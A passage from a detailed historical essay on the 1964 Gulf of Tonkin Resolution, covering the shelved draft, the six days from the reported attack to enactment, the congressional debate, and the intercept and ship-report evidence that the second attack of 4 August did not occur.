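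The paper assumed that the United States could defend its interests within these limits "over the next six months." Six months from 15 June would take Johnson past the November election. Bundy only had to show that Johnson could do without a resolution until the end of the year, not that a resolution was a bad idea. Based on the military advice from Honolulu, Johnson probably could do without one.

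Historians have explained the decision by domestic politics, and the election explains it better than the civil rights bill does. History.com's *Johnson decides against submitting resolution to Congress* gives the bill as the reason. The dates make this plausible for June. On 10 June, the day of the White House meeting, the Senate voted to end a long filibuster against the bill, and it passed the bill on 19 June. A fight over Vietnam in those nine days could have used up time and goodwill Johnson needed. But he signed the bill on 2 July and still did not send Congress a resolution that month.

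The election remained an obstacle for longer. The Pentagon Papers link the decision to the approaching party conventions and to Vietnam having become an election issue. Johnson was running as the moderate candidate, and asking Congress for power to fight in Asia would have made that harder. But the election was also William Bundy's reason for acting at once, so it cannot explain the outcome by itself. The administration probably held the draft back mainly because nothing happening in Southeast Asia required a vote that summer, and asking for one would certainly have started an argument.

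### Who held the draft, and what lay beside it

The State Department had copies or versions of the text, as did the White House from June at the latest. The State Department's source notes show how closely officials guarded the discussion around it. The record of the 10 June meeting is marked "Top Secret; Sensitive" and was in McGeorge Bundy's own file of meetings on Southeast Asia. His memorandum of that day and the paper for 15 June are also Top Secret. Johnson saw a separate memorandum that Bundy wrote to him on 10 June and returned it two days later. These records do not show how many people had a copy of the draft, but the senior officials in the restricted sessions at Honolulu had at least heard a text.

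Members of Congress knew something about the policy. According to the catalog entry for the Miller Center's *Conversation with Dean Rusk, June 9, 1964* (1964), Rusk told Johnson by phone on 9 June about his talks with Fulbright and two leading Republican senators, Bourke Hickenlooper and Everett Dirksen, and about William Bundy's meeting with the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The cataloger was not certain that the talks with the senators were about Laos and Vietnam. Rusk may have been sounding them out about a resolution, but the entry does not mention one or show that any of them saw the draft.

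After McNamara and the Joint Chiefs briefed the Foreign Relations Committee, Wayne Morse said that the United States was "headed straight for a major war in Asia," according to the CIA's *Summary of Congressional Comments Regarding Southeast Asia* (1964), dated 23 June. Fulbright said that he supported the present policy. Morse had not seen the draft, so he could criticize only the general direction of the policy.

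Keeping the draft secret therefore gave the administration a choice that it would have lost by introducing a bill. It could consider asking Congress, decide against it and keep the idea for later without anyone outside knowing. If Johnson had sent the resolution to Congress in June and then withdrawn it, Hanoi and Saigon might have taken this as a sign of weakness. His opponents at home would also have had weeks to study the wording and ask the disagreeable questions themselves.

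The text was also one of several things officials had ready, or nearly ready. On 30 May the Joint Chiefs sent McNamara estimates for three groups of targets in the North. They thought American planes from land bases and carriers could do 85 percent damage to the first group in twelve days and to all three in 46. South Vietnam's air force would have needed more than seven months for the first group alone.

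Taylor expected the civilians to prefer something smaller. In his *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Taylor)* of 5 June, he advised McNamara to have the Chiefs plan for limited strikes meant mainly as a demonstration, although he favored a heavier attack. McNamara approved Taylor's views on 10 June. At Honolulu, Lodge had already mentioned North Vietnam's torpedo boats as a possible target because he thought an attack on them would raise morale in Saigon. The July–October volume of *Military Pressures Against NVN* credits the speed of the August reprisal to earlier recommendations that officials had "placed on the shelf" with detailed targeting already worked out.

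Preparations for larger deployments were less complete. McNamara ordered the Army to improve its stocks in Thailand and Okinawa to equip infantry brigades arriving by air, and the administration made sure the press covered the work in Thailand. But the Pentagon Papers volume on the later buildup of ground troops notes that officials planned to increase pressure on the North without planning similarly for American ground forces in the South. The seven divisions McNamara mentioned at Honolulu were a precaution against China, and the plans did not include the long ground war that began in 1965.

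The case to be made at the United Nations was also unfinished. The Executive Committee had wanted to present secret evidence to the UN of Hanoi's responsibility. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, had explained the policy in a major speech on 21 May but did not address the Security Council on the subject again until 6 August. The Pentagon Papers call it doubtful that American diplomats used the secret evidence in the meantime.

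The administration kept preparing public opinion at home without the resolution. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 308* (1964), dated 22 June, put Robert Manning, the assistant secretary of state for public affairs, in charge of explaining the policy. In it, Johnson complained that he was "not satisfied with the performance of the several departments." Officials hoped to weaken support both for withdrawal and for attacking the North, and to build a large center behind the president. They also began a pamphlet answering critics' questions. This campaign overlapped a good deal with the one they would have needed for a resolution, so preparations did not stop completely in June.

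### Postponed or rejected

The papers do not record Johnson's decision. He was not at the 10 June meeting, and the files contain no account of the discussion on 15 June. He had met Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy for fifty minutes on the evening of 5 June, but the State Department's editors found no record of that meeting either. The Pentagon Papers state that the president's reaction "is not evident in the available documents" and infer it from what happened to the resolution.

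This is why accounts of the decision describe it differently. The February–June volume of *Military Pressures Against NVN* says Johnson decided "against" actions that would deepen American involvement, while its chronology describes the resolution as "deferred." History.com uses both "postpone" and "rejected" in one short article. McGeorge Bundy's phrase "do not now decide" suggests postponement, as does the six-month limit on his assumption. But nobody is known to have set a date for reconsidering the resolution, and a proposal without one can easily be shelved permanently. Johnson himself may not have distinguished between postponing the resolution and rejecting it.

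The New York Times wrote in 1971 that the administration regarded the planned resolution as "the equivalent of a declaration of war". This fits the scenario of 23 May, in which the vote was a step toward bombing, but not William Bundy's argument in June, when he wanted the resolution partly because he hoped to avoid attacking the North. Officials used the same proposal for both purposes within three weeks, and the wording of the May draft does not show which purpose a given official had in mind.

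The internal papers also give little support to the idea that officials put the draft aside to wait for an attack on a ship. The May scenario did not require an incident, and in June Bundy listed small reprisals among the things Johnson could do without a resolution. The Joint Chiefs did recommend provoking North Vietnam so that the United States could respond with a bombing campaign, but that was on 26 August, after Congress had passed the resolution.

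## The record of August 1964: from report to law in six days

When 4 August began in Washington, the resolution was a proposal that Johnson had not taken up in June, and six days later it was law. Most of the times for the first day come from a Defense Department chronology that Johnson commissioned and that Wright and Kraemer used in their history. The times when the commander's doubts arrived and the strike order went out come from *President Johnson Discusses an Incident in the Gulf of Tonkin* by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The times below are in Washington time, 11 hours behind the Gulf.

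| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 August, 8:13 a.m. | The NSA warns the Pentagon of an imminent North Vietnamese naval operation, possibly against the patrol |
| 9:12 a.m. | McNamara phones Johnson with the warning |
| About 10:00 a.m. | A message arrives that the destroyers are under attack |
| About 12:30 p.m. | McNamara and Rusk brief the National Security Council, which is already meeting about Cyprus |
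| About 1:00 to 3:00 p.m. | Johnson decides on air strikes over lunch |
| 1:27 p.m. | Washington receives the commander's message doubting many of the reported torpedoes |
| 4:47 p.m. | McNamara and the Joint Chiefs review the evidence |
| 5:19 p.m. | The Joint Chiefs send the strike order |
| 6:15 p.m. | The National Security Council meets again |
| 6:45 p.m. | Johnson meets 16 congressional leaders |
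| 10:43 p.m. | The first planes take off |
| 11:36 p.m. | Johnson addresses the nation |
| 5 August | Johnson sends his message to Congress, and Fulbright and Morgan introduce the resolution |
| 6 August | Committees of both houses hold hearings in the morning, and the Senate begins its debate in the afternoon |
| 7 August | The House passes the resolution 416 to 0, and the Senate passes it 88 to 2 |
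| 10 August | Johnson signs it |

### Choosing a reprisal

Johnson and McNamara discussed how to answer a second attack before anyone had reported one. In a call at 9:43 a.m., transcribed in the University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 4 August 1964*, Johnson complained that the United States only responded to events. He wanted "something that we've already picked out," so that he could hit about three targets quickly. McNamara promised to have a reprisal ready to discuss at lunch, in case an attack came in the next six to nine hours.

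The report of an attack came about twenty minutes later. McNamara's group at the Pentagon considered mining North Vietnam's ports and striking torpedo boats, oil depots, bridges and prestige targets such as a steel plant. During lunch the Joint Chiefs phoned to recommend hitting the boat bases and the oil depot at Vinh. Johnson agreed, but he rejected the mining and an attack on the port of Haiphong.

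Three minutes after the Chiefs' call, Washington received a message from Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers. He now doubted many of the reported torpedoes and suggested a "complete evaluation before any further action," as the Senate Historical Office quotes it. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the new Pacific commander, told the Pentagon at 2:08 that an attack had certainly happened, even if some of the reports were wrong. Herrick then cabled that the details were confusing but that he was sure the ambush was real.

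McNamara spent part of the afternoon checking on Herrick's doubts, so the National Security Archive goes a little too far in concluding that they had no effect on what officials did. At 4:47 he and the Chiefs settled on five pieces of evidence they considered conclusive, one of which was Sharp's own judgment. The strike order went out at 5:19, four minutes before Sharp called to say he no longer had any doubt. McNamara later testified that he had told Sharp not to act until they were "damned sure," so he could presumably still have stopped the planes. But by about 5 p.m. both main American wire services had reported a second attack, and if the strike had been called off, Johnson would have had to explain publicly why he was doing nothing.

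The National Security Council's evening meeting lasted 23 minutes. According to the Defense Department's chronology, McNamara presented a four-part plan: the strikes, reinforcements, a public announcement, and a joint resolution supporting "these actions and further actions, if necessary." Johnson asked for objections and heard none. In the State Department's notes of the meeting, Rusk was more tentative and wanted to ask the congressional leaders whether to seek a resolution at all.

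### Sixteen leaders and a broadcast

Johnson asked the leaders to keep what they heard in the closest confidence. He presented the attack as fact, telling them that "nine torpedoes were shot at our destroyers." He then read them the statement he planned to broadcast. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, a Massachusetts Republican, noticed that it used "limited" three times and suggested "determined" instead.

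The discussion of the resolution was short. "I don't ask you to draft the message," Johnson said, according to notes by his aide Walter Jenkins. "We have taken the resolutions you have had in the past." He thought they could produce a good text "with a minimum of doctoring." He then went around the table, and each leader expressed support in some form. Johnson later valued this record highly. In August 1967, when the war had become unpopular, someone attached an instruction in his name to the notes: "Put that on my desk—I'll need it every day." The source note is in the State Department's *U.S. Reaction To Events in the Gulf of Tonkin, August 1–10*.

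The leaders asked McCone about provocations by the allied side, according to Wright and Kraemer, who do not give his answer. At least one of the leaders, then, was already wondering about the raids. The Washington Post, however, reported the next morning that the leaders' only question was how Congress could show its agreement.

Johnson had hoped to speak to the country at 9 p.m., but he waited for the carriers to launch their planes to avoid warning North Vietnam. At 10:06 he reached Goldwater, who told the press a few minutes later that he approved. When Johnson went on the air, he said the leaders had assured him that Congress would pass the resolution "with overwhelming support." Anyone in Congress who opposed it would now have to defy the president, his election opponent and the leaders of both parties while American pilots were in action.

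Johnson sent his message to Congress on 5 August. Much of its argument predated the attacks. The text printed by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs repeats four propositions about Southeast Asia that Johnson had first set out on 2 June, including "America keeps her word." He added that the naval attacks were not the first on American forces, because communists in Laos had fired on American reconnaissance planes, but he did not mention the 34A raids.

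### The hearings of 6 August

Rusk, McNamara and General Earle Wheeler, who had succeeded Taylor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, appeared at 9 a.m. before a joint session of the Senate's Foreign Relations and Armed Services Committees. The session lasted just over an hour and a half. Most senators asked few substantive questions. Russell Long of Louisiana said he liked to be consulted, but told the witnesses that "the quicker you shoot back the better off you are."

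Rusk and McNamara then read the same statements to the House committee. McNamara described the Maddox's patrol as routine. He said that on 4 August the destroyers had been under continuous torpedo attack, that automatic weapons had fired on the Turner Joy while searchlights lit it up, and that at least two enemy boats had sunk. He gave no indication that Herrick had questioned any of this.

Rusk's statement dealt with several of the "disagreeable questions" that had worried officials in June. When he discussed what kinds of force the president might use, he said, "We cannot tell what steps may in the future be required." He said there was no need to spell out a domino theory to show why the region mattered, since communist doctrine and Hanoi and Beijing's support for it were enough. He also said that presidents had used force without a declaration of war at least 85 times. These answers satisfied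 nearly everyone in the room two days after a reported attack, though they would probably have led to weeks of argument in June.

Wayne Morse was the exception, charging that the destroyers had been in the Gulf to back up South Vietnamese raids. McNamara replied, "Our ships had absolutely no knowledge of it, were not connected with it," as quoted in *Military Pressures Against North Vietnam*, the Pentagon Papers volume on July to October. This was true in a narrow sense, because Herrick did not know where or when the raids took place. But senior naval commanders knew about the raids, and on the night of the second one the Pacific command had ordered the patrol to avoid interfering with them. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Aftermath of the Gulf of Tonkin Incident* reports that officials told senators the Navy was neither involved in South Vietnamese activities in the area nor aware of them,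 but the claim that it was unaware was false.

McNamara also told the Senate committees about South Vietnamese junk patrols, which were separate from the 34A raids. The junks had searched 149,000 vessels in seven months for smuggled men and supplies, and had moved farther north as their numbers grew. The government in Saigon acknowledged these patrols, while the 34A raids were covert attacks. A senator who heard only about the junks would have had a much milder picture of what was happening on the coast.

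Morse had weakened his case by overstating it. Johnson said Morse had claimed on television that the destroyers were launching the South Vietnamese boats, and there is no evidence that they were. McNamara could fairly deny that the ships and the raiders had worked together, but his denial that the raids could have looked like a provocation was much harder to defend. Later that day, McNamara said of Morse, "I think I finally shut him up," in a phone call with Johnson transcribed in the University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 6 August 1964*.

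The sources disagree about the Senate committee vote. Wright and Kraemer give 31 to 1 for the two Senate committees together, the Senate Historical Office gives 14 to 1, and McNamara told Johnson it was 16 to 1. The smaller figures probably cover only Foreign Relations. In every version, Morse cast the only vote against. The House committee voted 29 to 0, with two members voting "present."

McNamara thought the two House members had held back because they feared "another Korea" and a "no-win policy." Senator Strom Thurmond of South Carolina voted for the resolution but wanted to attack North Vietnam. So several of the doubters in committee wanted more force, which the resolution also allowed. McNamara told Johnson that there was nearly unanimous support for whatever he might do in the future, and "generally a blank check authorization for further action." In June, officials had put the blank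 check first on a list of questions they did not want to answer.

In the same call McNamara said that Representative George Mahon of Texas wanted to hold another hearing on Vietnam the next day, with McCone as the proposed witness. Johnson said Mahon "oughtn't to be holding hearings until we get that through," and suggested the following week because, he said, everyone was working day and night on the resolution. The delay also meant that nobody could question McCone before the vote. Johnson had just complained that McCone went "pretty far the other day in discussing all we were doing."

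### The debate and the votes

The Senate began its debate that afternoon with few senators in the chamber. The Senate Historical Office says that Fulbright had obtained unanimous consent to limit debate to three hours, but the New York Times reporter Kenworthy, in *Congress Backs President on Southeast Asia Moves; Khanh Sets State of Siege*, reported that it lasted nine. The limit may have applied only to the second day. The House debated for 40 minutes.

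Morse had begun objecting on 5 August, when Fulbright introduced the resolution. He criticized the government for treating every conflict as one between communism and freedom, according to McGraw Hill's *The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution and the U.S. Senate Debate*. His main argument, though, was constitutional. Only Congress can declare war, and he called the resolution "a predated declaration of war" because members would be consenting to a war before they knew which one. Kenworthy found no support for this view among other members, many of whom thought that Johnson could already repel attacks as commander in chief. That was true of the reprisal, but it left Morse's point about a larger war unanswered.

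Ernest Gruening of Alaska objected to the policy itself. He saw the attacks as a foreseeable result of American military involvement in the region, according to the excerpts in Vassar College's *The Senate Debates the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, August 6–7, 1964*. He warned that the resolution would let the president send troops to South Vietnam, North Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Thailand, and he called it an authorization for "escalation unlimited."

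John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether senators were giving the president advance authority to do whatever he thought necessary to defend South Vietnam or any other country under the treaty. Fulbright said he thought so. Cooper then asked whether this included "such force as could lead into war." Fulbright replied, "That is the way I would interpret it." He pointed out that Congress could withdraw its approval by concurrent resolution, and he hoped the president would consult congressional leaders, though "he does not have to do that."

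Fulbright's answers to Cooper made the scope of the power clear to anyone who listened, so it is hard to argue that Congress misunderstood the wording. Members had much less information about whether Johnson would use that power. Fulbright repeated the administration's assurance that it did not intend to expand the war, and he appeared to believe it.

Gaylord Nelson, a Wisconsin Democrat, tried to get that assurance into the text. He first asked whether Congress was agreeing in advance that the president could land as many divisions as he liked and attack North Vietnam directly. Fulbright replied, "I do not know what the limits are." He said he would deplore a large landing of troops but could not promise there would not be one.

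On 7 August Nelson proposed an amendment. It described American policy as limited to aid, training and military advice, and said that the country should keep trying to avoid direct involvement "except when provoked to a greater response." Fulbright called it unobjectionable and an accurate reflection of the president's policy as he understood it. But he refused to accept it because the House was voting on the original text, and any change by the Senate would require a conference to reconcile the two versions. Nelson decided that Fulbright's statement had put the policy on the record, withdrew his proposal and voted yes.

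The amendment would not have restricted Johnson much, since it made an exception for provocation, but its failure shows why a finished text was hard to change once it reached Congress. The administration had given both houses identical wording, so any improvement, even one that nobody opposed, meant a delay, and the sponsors had presented quick passage as part of the message to Hanoi.

Ten absent senators indicated that they would have voted yes. In the House, Adam Clayton Powell of New York voted "present." Some who voted yes described their vote narrowly. Melvin Laird, a Wisconsin Republican, said that the reprisal was appropriate but that the country still needed a policy for the land war. Several representatives said they were not giving the president a free hand in Asia, but these speeches did not change the law. When Johnson signed the resolution on 10 August, he said he had submitted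 his course to the people's representatives "for them to verify it or veto it."

### What Congress had not heard

Members knew that the resolution came from the executive branch, that it was broad, and that Johnson had already bombed North Vietnam. There is no evidence that they knew about the May draft. Johnson's remark about using earlier resolutions as a model was accurate, since the May draft had borrowed from the 1957 Middle East law, but it gave the leaders no reason to suspect ten weeks of preparation. Wright and Kraemer list the Senate hearing of 6 August among the occasions when officials testified on the issues raised by the earlier drafts. But the prepared statements do not mention those drafts, and the Senate Historical Office treats the early drafting as something discovered in later hearings. The committee published the transcript only in 1966, with deletions, and the State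 Department's editors found no record of the House committee's discussion beyond the statements.

The raids were less secret. In a call on 3 August, McNamara proposed explaining Operations Plan 34A to congressional leaders, and Johnson agreed, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 3 August 1964*. Johnson asked only that it be done quietly, so that members would not make speeches about it. The National Security Archive infers from this call that McNamara later denied the raids publicly on Johnson's instructions. The transcript does not support that inference well, since Johnson tells McNamara to inform Everett Dirksen, the Senate's Republican leader.

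What McNamara told senators that afternoon is uncertain. The University of Virginia Press's editors, citing the historian Robert Mann, say that McNamara, Rusk and Wheeler called the first attack "entirely unprovoked." By 6 August Hubert Humphrey, soon to be Johnson's running mate, was telling reporters about covert operations in the area. In a call published as KC Johnson's *LBJ & James Rowe, 6 Aug. 1964*, the president complained that Humphrey was destroying himself "with his big mouth." A senator who had followed the news closely could therefore have suspected that the raids and the attacks were connected.

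Herrick's doubts were the best kept of the three secrets. The Senate Historical Office says that the administration did not share them with Congress, and they do not appear in Johnson's message or the prepared statements. Officials could say in their defense that by the evening of 4 August both Herrick and Sharp believed the attack had happened. But if members of Congress had heard that the first reports were partly wrong, they might have asked for the full evaluation Herrick wanted, which would have taken longer than three days. McNamara had to go back over his account when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned him, as recorded in *The Gulf of Tonkin, The 1964 Incidents* (1968).

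### Was it all "on the shelf"?

Within a week the administration had bombed North Vietnam, reinforced the Pacific, obtained the resolution and sent Hanoi a warning through a Canadian diplomat. According to *Military Pressures Against North Vietnam*, officials could move this fast because each measure had been "proposed and staffed in detail months before." Yet the same volume describes the deliberations just before the reprisal as "largely ad hoc" and reports finding no trace of the meetings and memoranda that normally precede a coordinated campaign. Both statements can be true if officials were improvising with measures they had already prepared, though some of those measures were much readier than others.

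The explanation fits the reinforcements best. Officials took selected units from an existing plan, OPLAN 37-64, which listed forces for deterring a communist response. The orders left the Pentagon shortly after Johnson's meeting with the leaders, and McNamara announced the deployments soon after midnight.

The target studies for the air strikes were finished only a day before they were needed, not "months before". On the afternoon of 3 August McNamara told Johnson that the Pentagon had "just completed" detailed studies of targets in the North, with photographs, numbers of sorties and bomb loads, and that he was about to go over the final work with the Chiefs. On 4 August Sharp was still suggesting targets by phone. The mines that McNamara considered were in the Philippines, 48 hours away, and the first planes took off nearly four hours later than he had estimated at lunch.

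The substance of the resolution was settled, but its wording was not. Johnson told the leaders that he would probably make changes, and drafting continued into the night in response to their comments. The supporting arguments were also incomplete. The four propositions and draft answers to likely questions dated from June, but officials spent the afternoon of 4 August writing papers on communist intentions and the law of the high seas.

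The May draft probably saved few hours of writing, but the earlier work saved more time by settling arguments inside the government. Rusk, McNamara, McCone and the Bundys had spent late May and June debating whether to go to Congress, for what purpose, and how broad a request to make. The records of 4 August show none of them reopening those questions, and the Council spent only 23 minutes on the whole plan.

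The planning also widened the resolution's scope. If officials had been thinking only about torpedo boats, they might have asked Congress to support the defense of American ships, which is roughly what the first clause of section 1 does. But they also added a power to fight for other countries in Southeast Asia. They had wanted this power since May for reasons unrelated to ships, so in August no one had to persuade them that a naval incident called for it. A drafter with only the Eisenhower resolutions to work from would have had to make that case to his superiors.

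This preparation did not secure the votes in Congress, as McGeorge Bundy had recognized in his June memorandum. He wrote that "in the absence of acute emergency" the administration could get a resolution only within the next three weeks, but that if the situation changed drastically, it could "readily respond by emergency session." The May timetable had allowed ten days between the president's speech and the vote. In August, the vote came less than three days after the speech. In 1957, with no American ship under attack, the Senate had debated Eisenhower's Middle East resolution for 13 days.

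Kenworthy found general agreement in both houses that Congress could not reject the request without appearing to abandon the president. George Aiken of Vermont, a Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, had thought for months that the war would expand and that it should not. He told the Senate that he must support the president whether the decision was right or wrong, and he voted yes "with misgivings."

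## Ship reports and intercepts: did the second attack happen?

Congress stated in the resolution that the second attack happened, but most historians who have studied the incident think it did not. Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, gives the fullest account of the evidence in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which the agency printed in its classified journal in 2001 and released in November 2005. The agency had based its official version, in which both attacks took place, on 15 reports and translations of intercepted messages, but Hanyok found 122 such reports and translations.

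### What a real attack looked like

On the afternoon of 2 August, the crew of the destroyer Maddox could see the boats chasing them. Herrick's report from that evening, in the Navy Department Library's *Formerly Classified Documents from 2 August*, describes three torpedo launches. Two torpedoes passed down the starboard side after the ship turned hard to port, and nobody saw the third one run. Photographs show a torpedo boat under fire, and a machine-gun bullet left a hole in the Maddox.

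One American fighter landed at Danang with damage, and the Navy could not tell whether the enemy or debris from the plane's own rockets had caused it. McNamara claimed that the North Vietnamese had fired first, but the Maddox had fired warning shots before they attacked.

American listening stations had also picked up signs of the attack beforehand. Late that morning they intercepted a message in which a patrol boat acknowledged its orders and mentioned torpedoes. Naval headquarters in Haiphong ordered the torpedo boats "not to make war by day," but the order arrived too late or their commander ignored it. The North Vietnamese later gave a similar account, according to Edwin Moïse, whose *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War* (1996) was the most complete history before Hanyok's study. Early on 3 August a patrol boat radioed a report of the battle, with times. The Americans therefore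 had a record of how the North Vietnamese navy communicated before, during and after an attack on a ship.

The evidence for the second incident differs in almost every respect.

| Kind of evidence | 2 August | 4 August |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings | The crew watched the boats in daylight | A few sailors reported a torpedo track, a searchlight or cabin lights; pilots saw no boats |
| Photographs | A torpedo boat under fire | None |
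| Damage to the destroyers | One bullet hole | None |
| Torpedoes | Three launches seen, two torpedoes passing the ship | Sonar reports, nearly all of which Herrick soon discounted |
| Intercepted orders | An attack order and a conflicting recall | Orders about towing and refueling damaged boats |
| Enemy radar | None detected during the attack | In use earlier in the day, none detected during the fight |
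| North Vietnam's own messages afterward | A report of the battle and a list of damage | No mention of a battle that night |

### The night of 4 August

That evening Marines at Phu Bai, a listening station in South Vietnam, sent out the most urgent kind of alert, warning that North Vietnam might be planning a naval operation against the patrol that night. A second report named three boats that had orders to prepare for "military operations." The intercepted message did not mention a target or an enemy. The Marines had inferred the target, and *hanh quan*, the Vietnamese phrase they translated as "military operations," can also mean a march or a voyage.

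The Navy's station at San Miguel in the Philippines read the same message as an instruction about refueling a torpedo boat. It gave its version a lower priority, so the report went out about two hours after the shooting had stopped. Phu Bai itself reported, almost at the moment the destroyers opened fire, that a tug would tow one of the three boats to port for repairs. Two days after a real attack, the Marines' first reading was understandable. But Herrick did not know that it was only an interpretation. He told his superiors that an attack by torpedo boats was imminent, and his crews expected one that night.

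The destroyers also had poor equipment for judging what was around them. On 2 August Herrick had reported that the Maddox's air-search radar was not working and that a fire-control radar on the Turner Joy was out of action indefinitely. The night of the 4th brought low cloud and swells of three to six feet. The first radar contacts, more than 40 miles away, faded without coming near. Another appeared at 15 miles, and pilots who flew to the spot could see the destroyers' wakes clearly but no boats.

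Then the Maddox picked up something 9,800 yards to the east, closing at nearly 40 knots. At 6,200 yards it seemed to turn away, and officers aboard took this for the turn a boat makes after launching a torpedo. North Vietnamese crews were supposed to launch from less than 1,000 yards. The sonar operator had heard a burst of noise but did not report it as a torpedo, and the officers in the ship's combat information center decided it was one.

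Over the next two hours the Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds at contacts that appeared from every direction, lasted a few sweeps of the radar and vanished. The Maddox fired at the first contact and never found another target. The man who directed its guns thought he had been shooting at waves. The Turner Joy's sonar detected no torpedoes all night, but the Maddox's sonar operator reported more of them whenever either ship swerved to avoid one. Herrick and his officers eventually realized that the rudders were reflecting the noise of the ships' own propellers.

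The number of torpedoes reported should alone have raised doubts. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Chronology of Events* (1964), Admiral Sharp told the Pentagon in the early afternoon, Washington time, that there had been about 13. Hanyok puts the total at more than two dozen. An hour earlier, Sharp had estimated that three to six boats were involved. The standard North Vietnamese torpedo boat carried two torpedoes, so six boats could have launched only 12.

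James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who was flying over the ships, later wrote that he had "the best seat in the house" and saw no boats or torpedo wakes, "nothing but black sea and American firepower." His account appeared 20 years afterward, but it agrees with the carrier Ticonderoga's report that night that its pilots had seen no vessels or wakes except those of the two destroyers.

### The commander's doubts and the strike order

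In a message at 1:27 p.m. Washington time, Herrick blamed many of the contacts on "freak weather effects" and "over-eager" sonarmen, and pointed out that the Maddox had made no visual sightings. About half an hour later he wrote that the action left "many doubts except for apparent attempted ambush at beginning." He suggested searching the area from the air for wreckage in the morning.

The later message only weakly supported Washington's belief in an attack. Herrick was vouching for just the opening minutes, and he interpreted those in light of a mistaken alert. Just before 6 p.m., about 40 minutes after the strike order had gone out, he sent a final report. He now discounted every torpedo except possibly the first, and stated that the Maddox had "never positively identified a boat as such."

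At 4:08 p.m. McNamara asked Sharp whether there might have been no attack. Sharp said there was a "slight possibility" and recommended holding the order to strike until they had "a definite indication that this happened." McNamara's testimony that he had wanted to be "damned sure" is partly fair, because he agreed to wait. The carrier Constellation first received the strike message with instructions not to act on it, and didn't get the order to go ahead until 7:50 p.m.

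But in the same call McNamara worked out that they could wait two more hours for confirmation and still have an hour before the planned strike. He also did not want to announce an attack without saying how the United States would respond. The press article *Tonkin* describes Johnson insisting on action soon enough to announce on television that night, while his staff were still trying to find out what had happened.

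At 5:23 p.m. Sharp told the Pentagon he was satisfied that the second attack had happened, because the North Vietnamese had reported losing two boats in a message that was intercepted. This "pins it down better than anything so far," he said, as Hanyok quotes him in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). Two of the five pieces of evidence that McNamara and the Joint Chiefs had considered conclusive came from the translation of that message. A third was Sharp's own judgment, which by the time of this call also depended heavily on the translation.

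Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, argues in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) that Johnson's administration ordered the strikes mainly because of what sailors on the destroyers had reported, rather than the intercepts. McNamara's words that evening count against this. He told the National Security Council that "only highly classified information nails down the incident," according to the State Department's notes. He added that they could not use that information in public.

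### The message about losses

The NSA had issued its translation that afternoon. The North Vietnamese claimed to have shot down two planes, said they had "sacrificed two ships," and thought they might have damaged an enemy ship. McNamara took this for North Vietnam's own account of the battle.

The timing makes that almost impossible. The North Vietnamese logged the message as ready to send about an hour after the destroyers opened fire and nearly an hour before the shooting ended. Before that, someone had to write it and encrypt it by hand. The sender was probably headquarters in Haiphong, which could only have known about a battle at sea from an earlier message. The events it reported therefore probably happened no later than the first American shot.

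San Miguel, which intercepted the message, had translated the passage about losses differently, as saying that the North Vietnamese had "sacrificed two comrades." The Vietnamese for "comrade" is *dong chi* and for "boat" is *tau*, so a translator could hardly confuse them. Moïse had pointed out the difficulty in 1996, when he had only heavily censored copies of the reports. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him the phrase could mean either two boats or two men, so someone had at least raised the question at the White House.

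Hanyok also found that the translation combined two messages. San Miguel had intercepted them four minutes apart, and the second had its own serial number. The first, about two planes and two comrades, matches what the North Vietnamese navy was claiming about 2 August. The second reported aircraft falling into the sea and an enemy vessel that was perhaps damaged. It probably described the night of 4 August as seen from the coast or from boats close to it, while American planes dropped flares and the destroyers' guns flashed beyond the horizon. After someone at the NSA joined the two messages, losses from the first battle appeared to have happened in a second.

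Fewer than ten people handled the reports in the NSA's crisis center, working shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were barely a year or two out of language school. One of them recalled that they were unsure whether the message referred to that night's events. They decided that it did because the times roughly coincided, a judgment Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss."

### The missing boats

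The three boats in the original alert were busy with salvage. One was a torpedo boat that the Maddox and its air cover had damaged on 2 August, and the other two were patrol boats helping to get it home. The NSA then suggested that other boats, from the base at Quang Khe far to the south, had attacked the destroyers.

Hanyok calculated how fast the boats would have had to travel, though he seems to have mixed up knots and miles per hour. His distances and times imply that patrol boats from Quang Khe would have needed about 77 knots to circle round and approach from the east, but their top speed was 44. Torpedo boats from Port Wallut in the north would have needed about 60 knots and could reach only 50. He assumed that the boats set out when Phu Bai issued its alert. But the Marines had intercepted the supposed order almost two hours earlier, and boats that left then could have arrived in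 time, though the patrol boats would have had to run at almost top speed. Speed does not rule out an attack, but no intercept shows any boats taking such a course.

The North Vietnamese navy did not seem to know where the destroyers were. About an hour after the shooting began, Port Wallut sent a boat a position for them that was off by about 80 nautical miles and told it to "go close to shore." Earlier that evening, a patrol boat had warned that the salvage tug should avoid the American ships if it met them. Any attackers would also have had to find two darkened destroyers at night, far from land, without switching on their own radar.

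The listeners picked up no attack orders either. The officer in charge of the intercept team on the Maddox told Moïse, "I can't believe that somebody wouldn't have picked up something." On 6 August one North Vietnamese naval station sent another a summary of the recent fighting. It covered the battle of 2 August and the American air strikes of 5 August, but not the night of 4 August. Embarrassment probably doesn't explain the omission, because the North Vietnamese had lost heavily on both days the summary covered.

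Giles agrees that there was no attack, but he cautions that the intercepts cannot prove it, since the absence of a message is only circumstantial evidence. This objection would be serious if the absence of a message were the only evidence. But the same stations had followed an actual attack two days earlier, and on 4 August they intercepted messages showing what the boats were doing instead.

### How the NSA presented the evidence

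A single bad translation during a crisis would be easy to explain, but Hanyok's more serious finding concerns the days and weeks that followed, when analysts had time to read everything.

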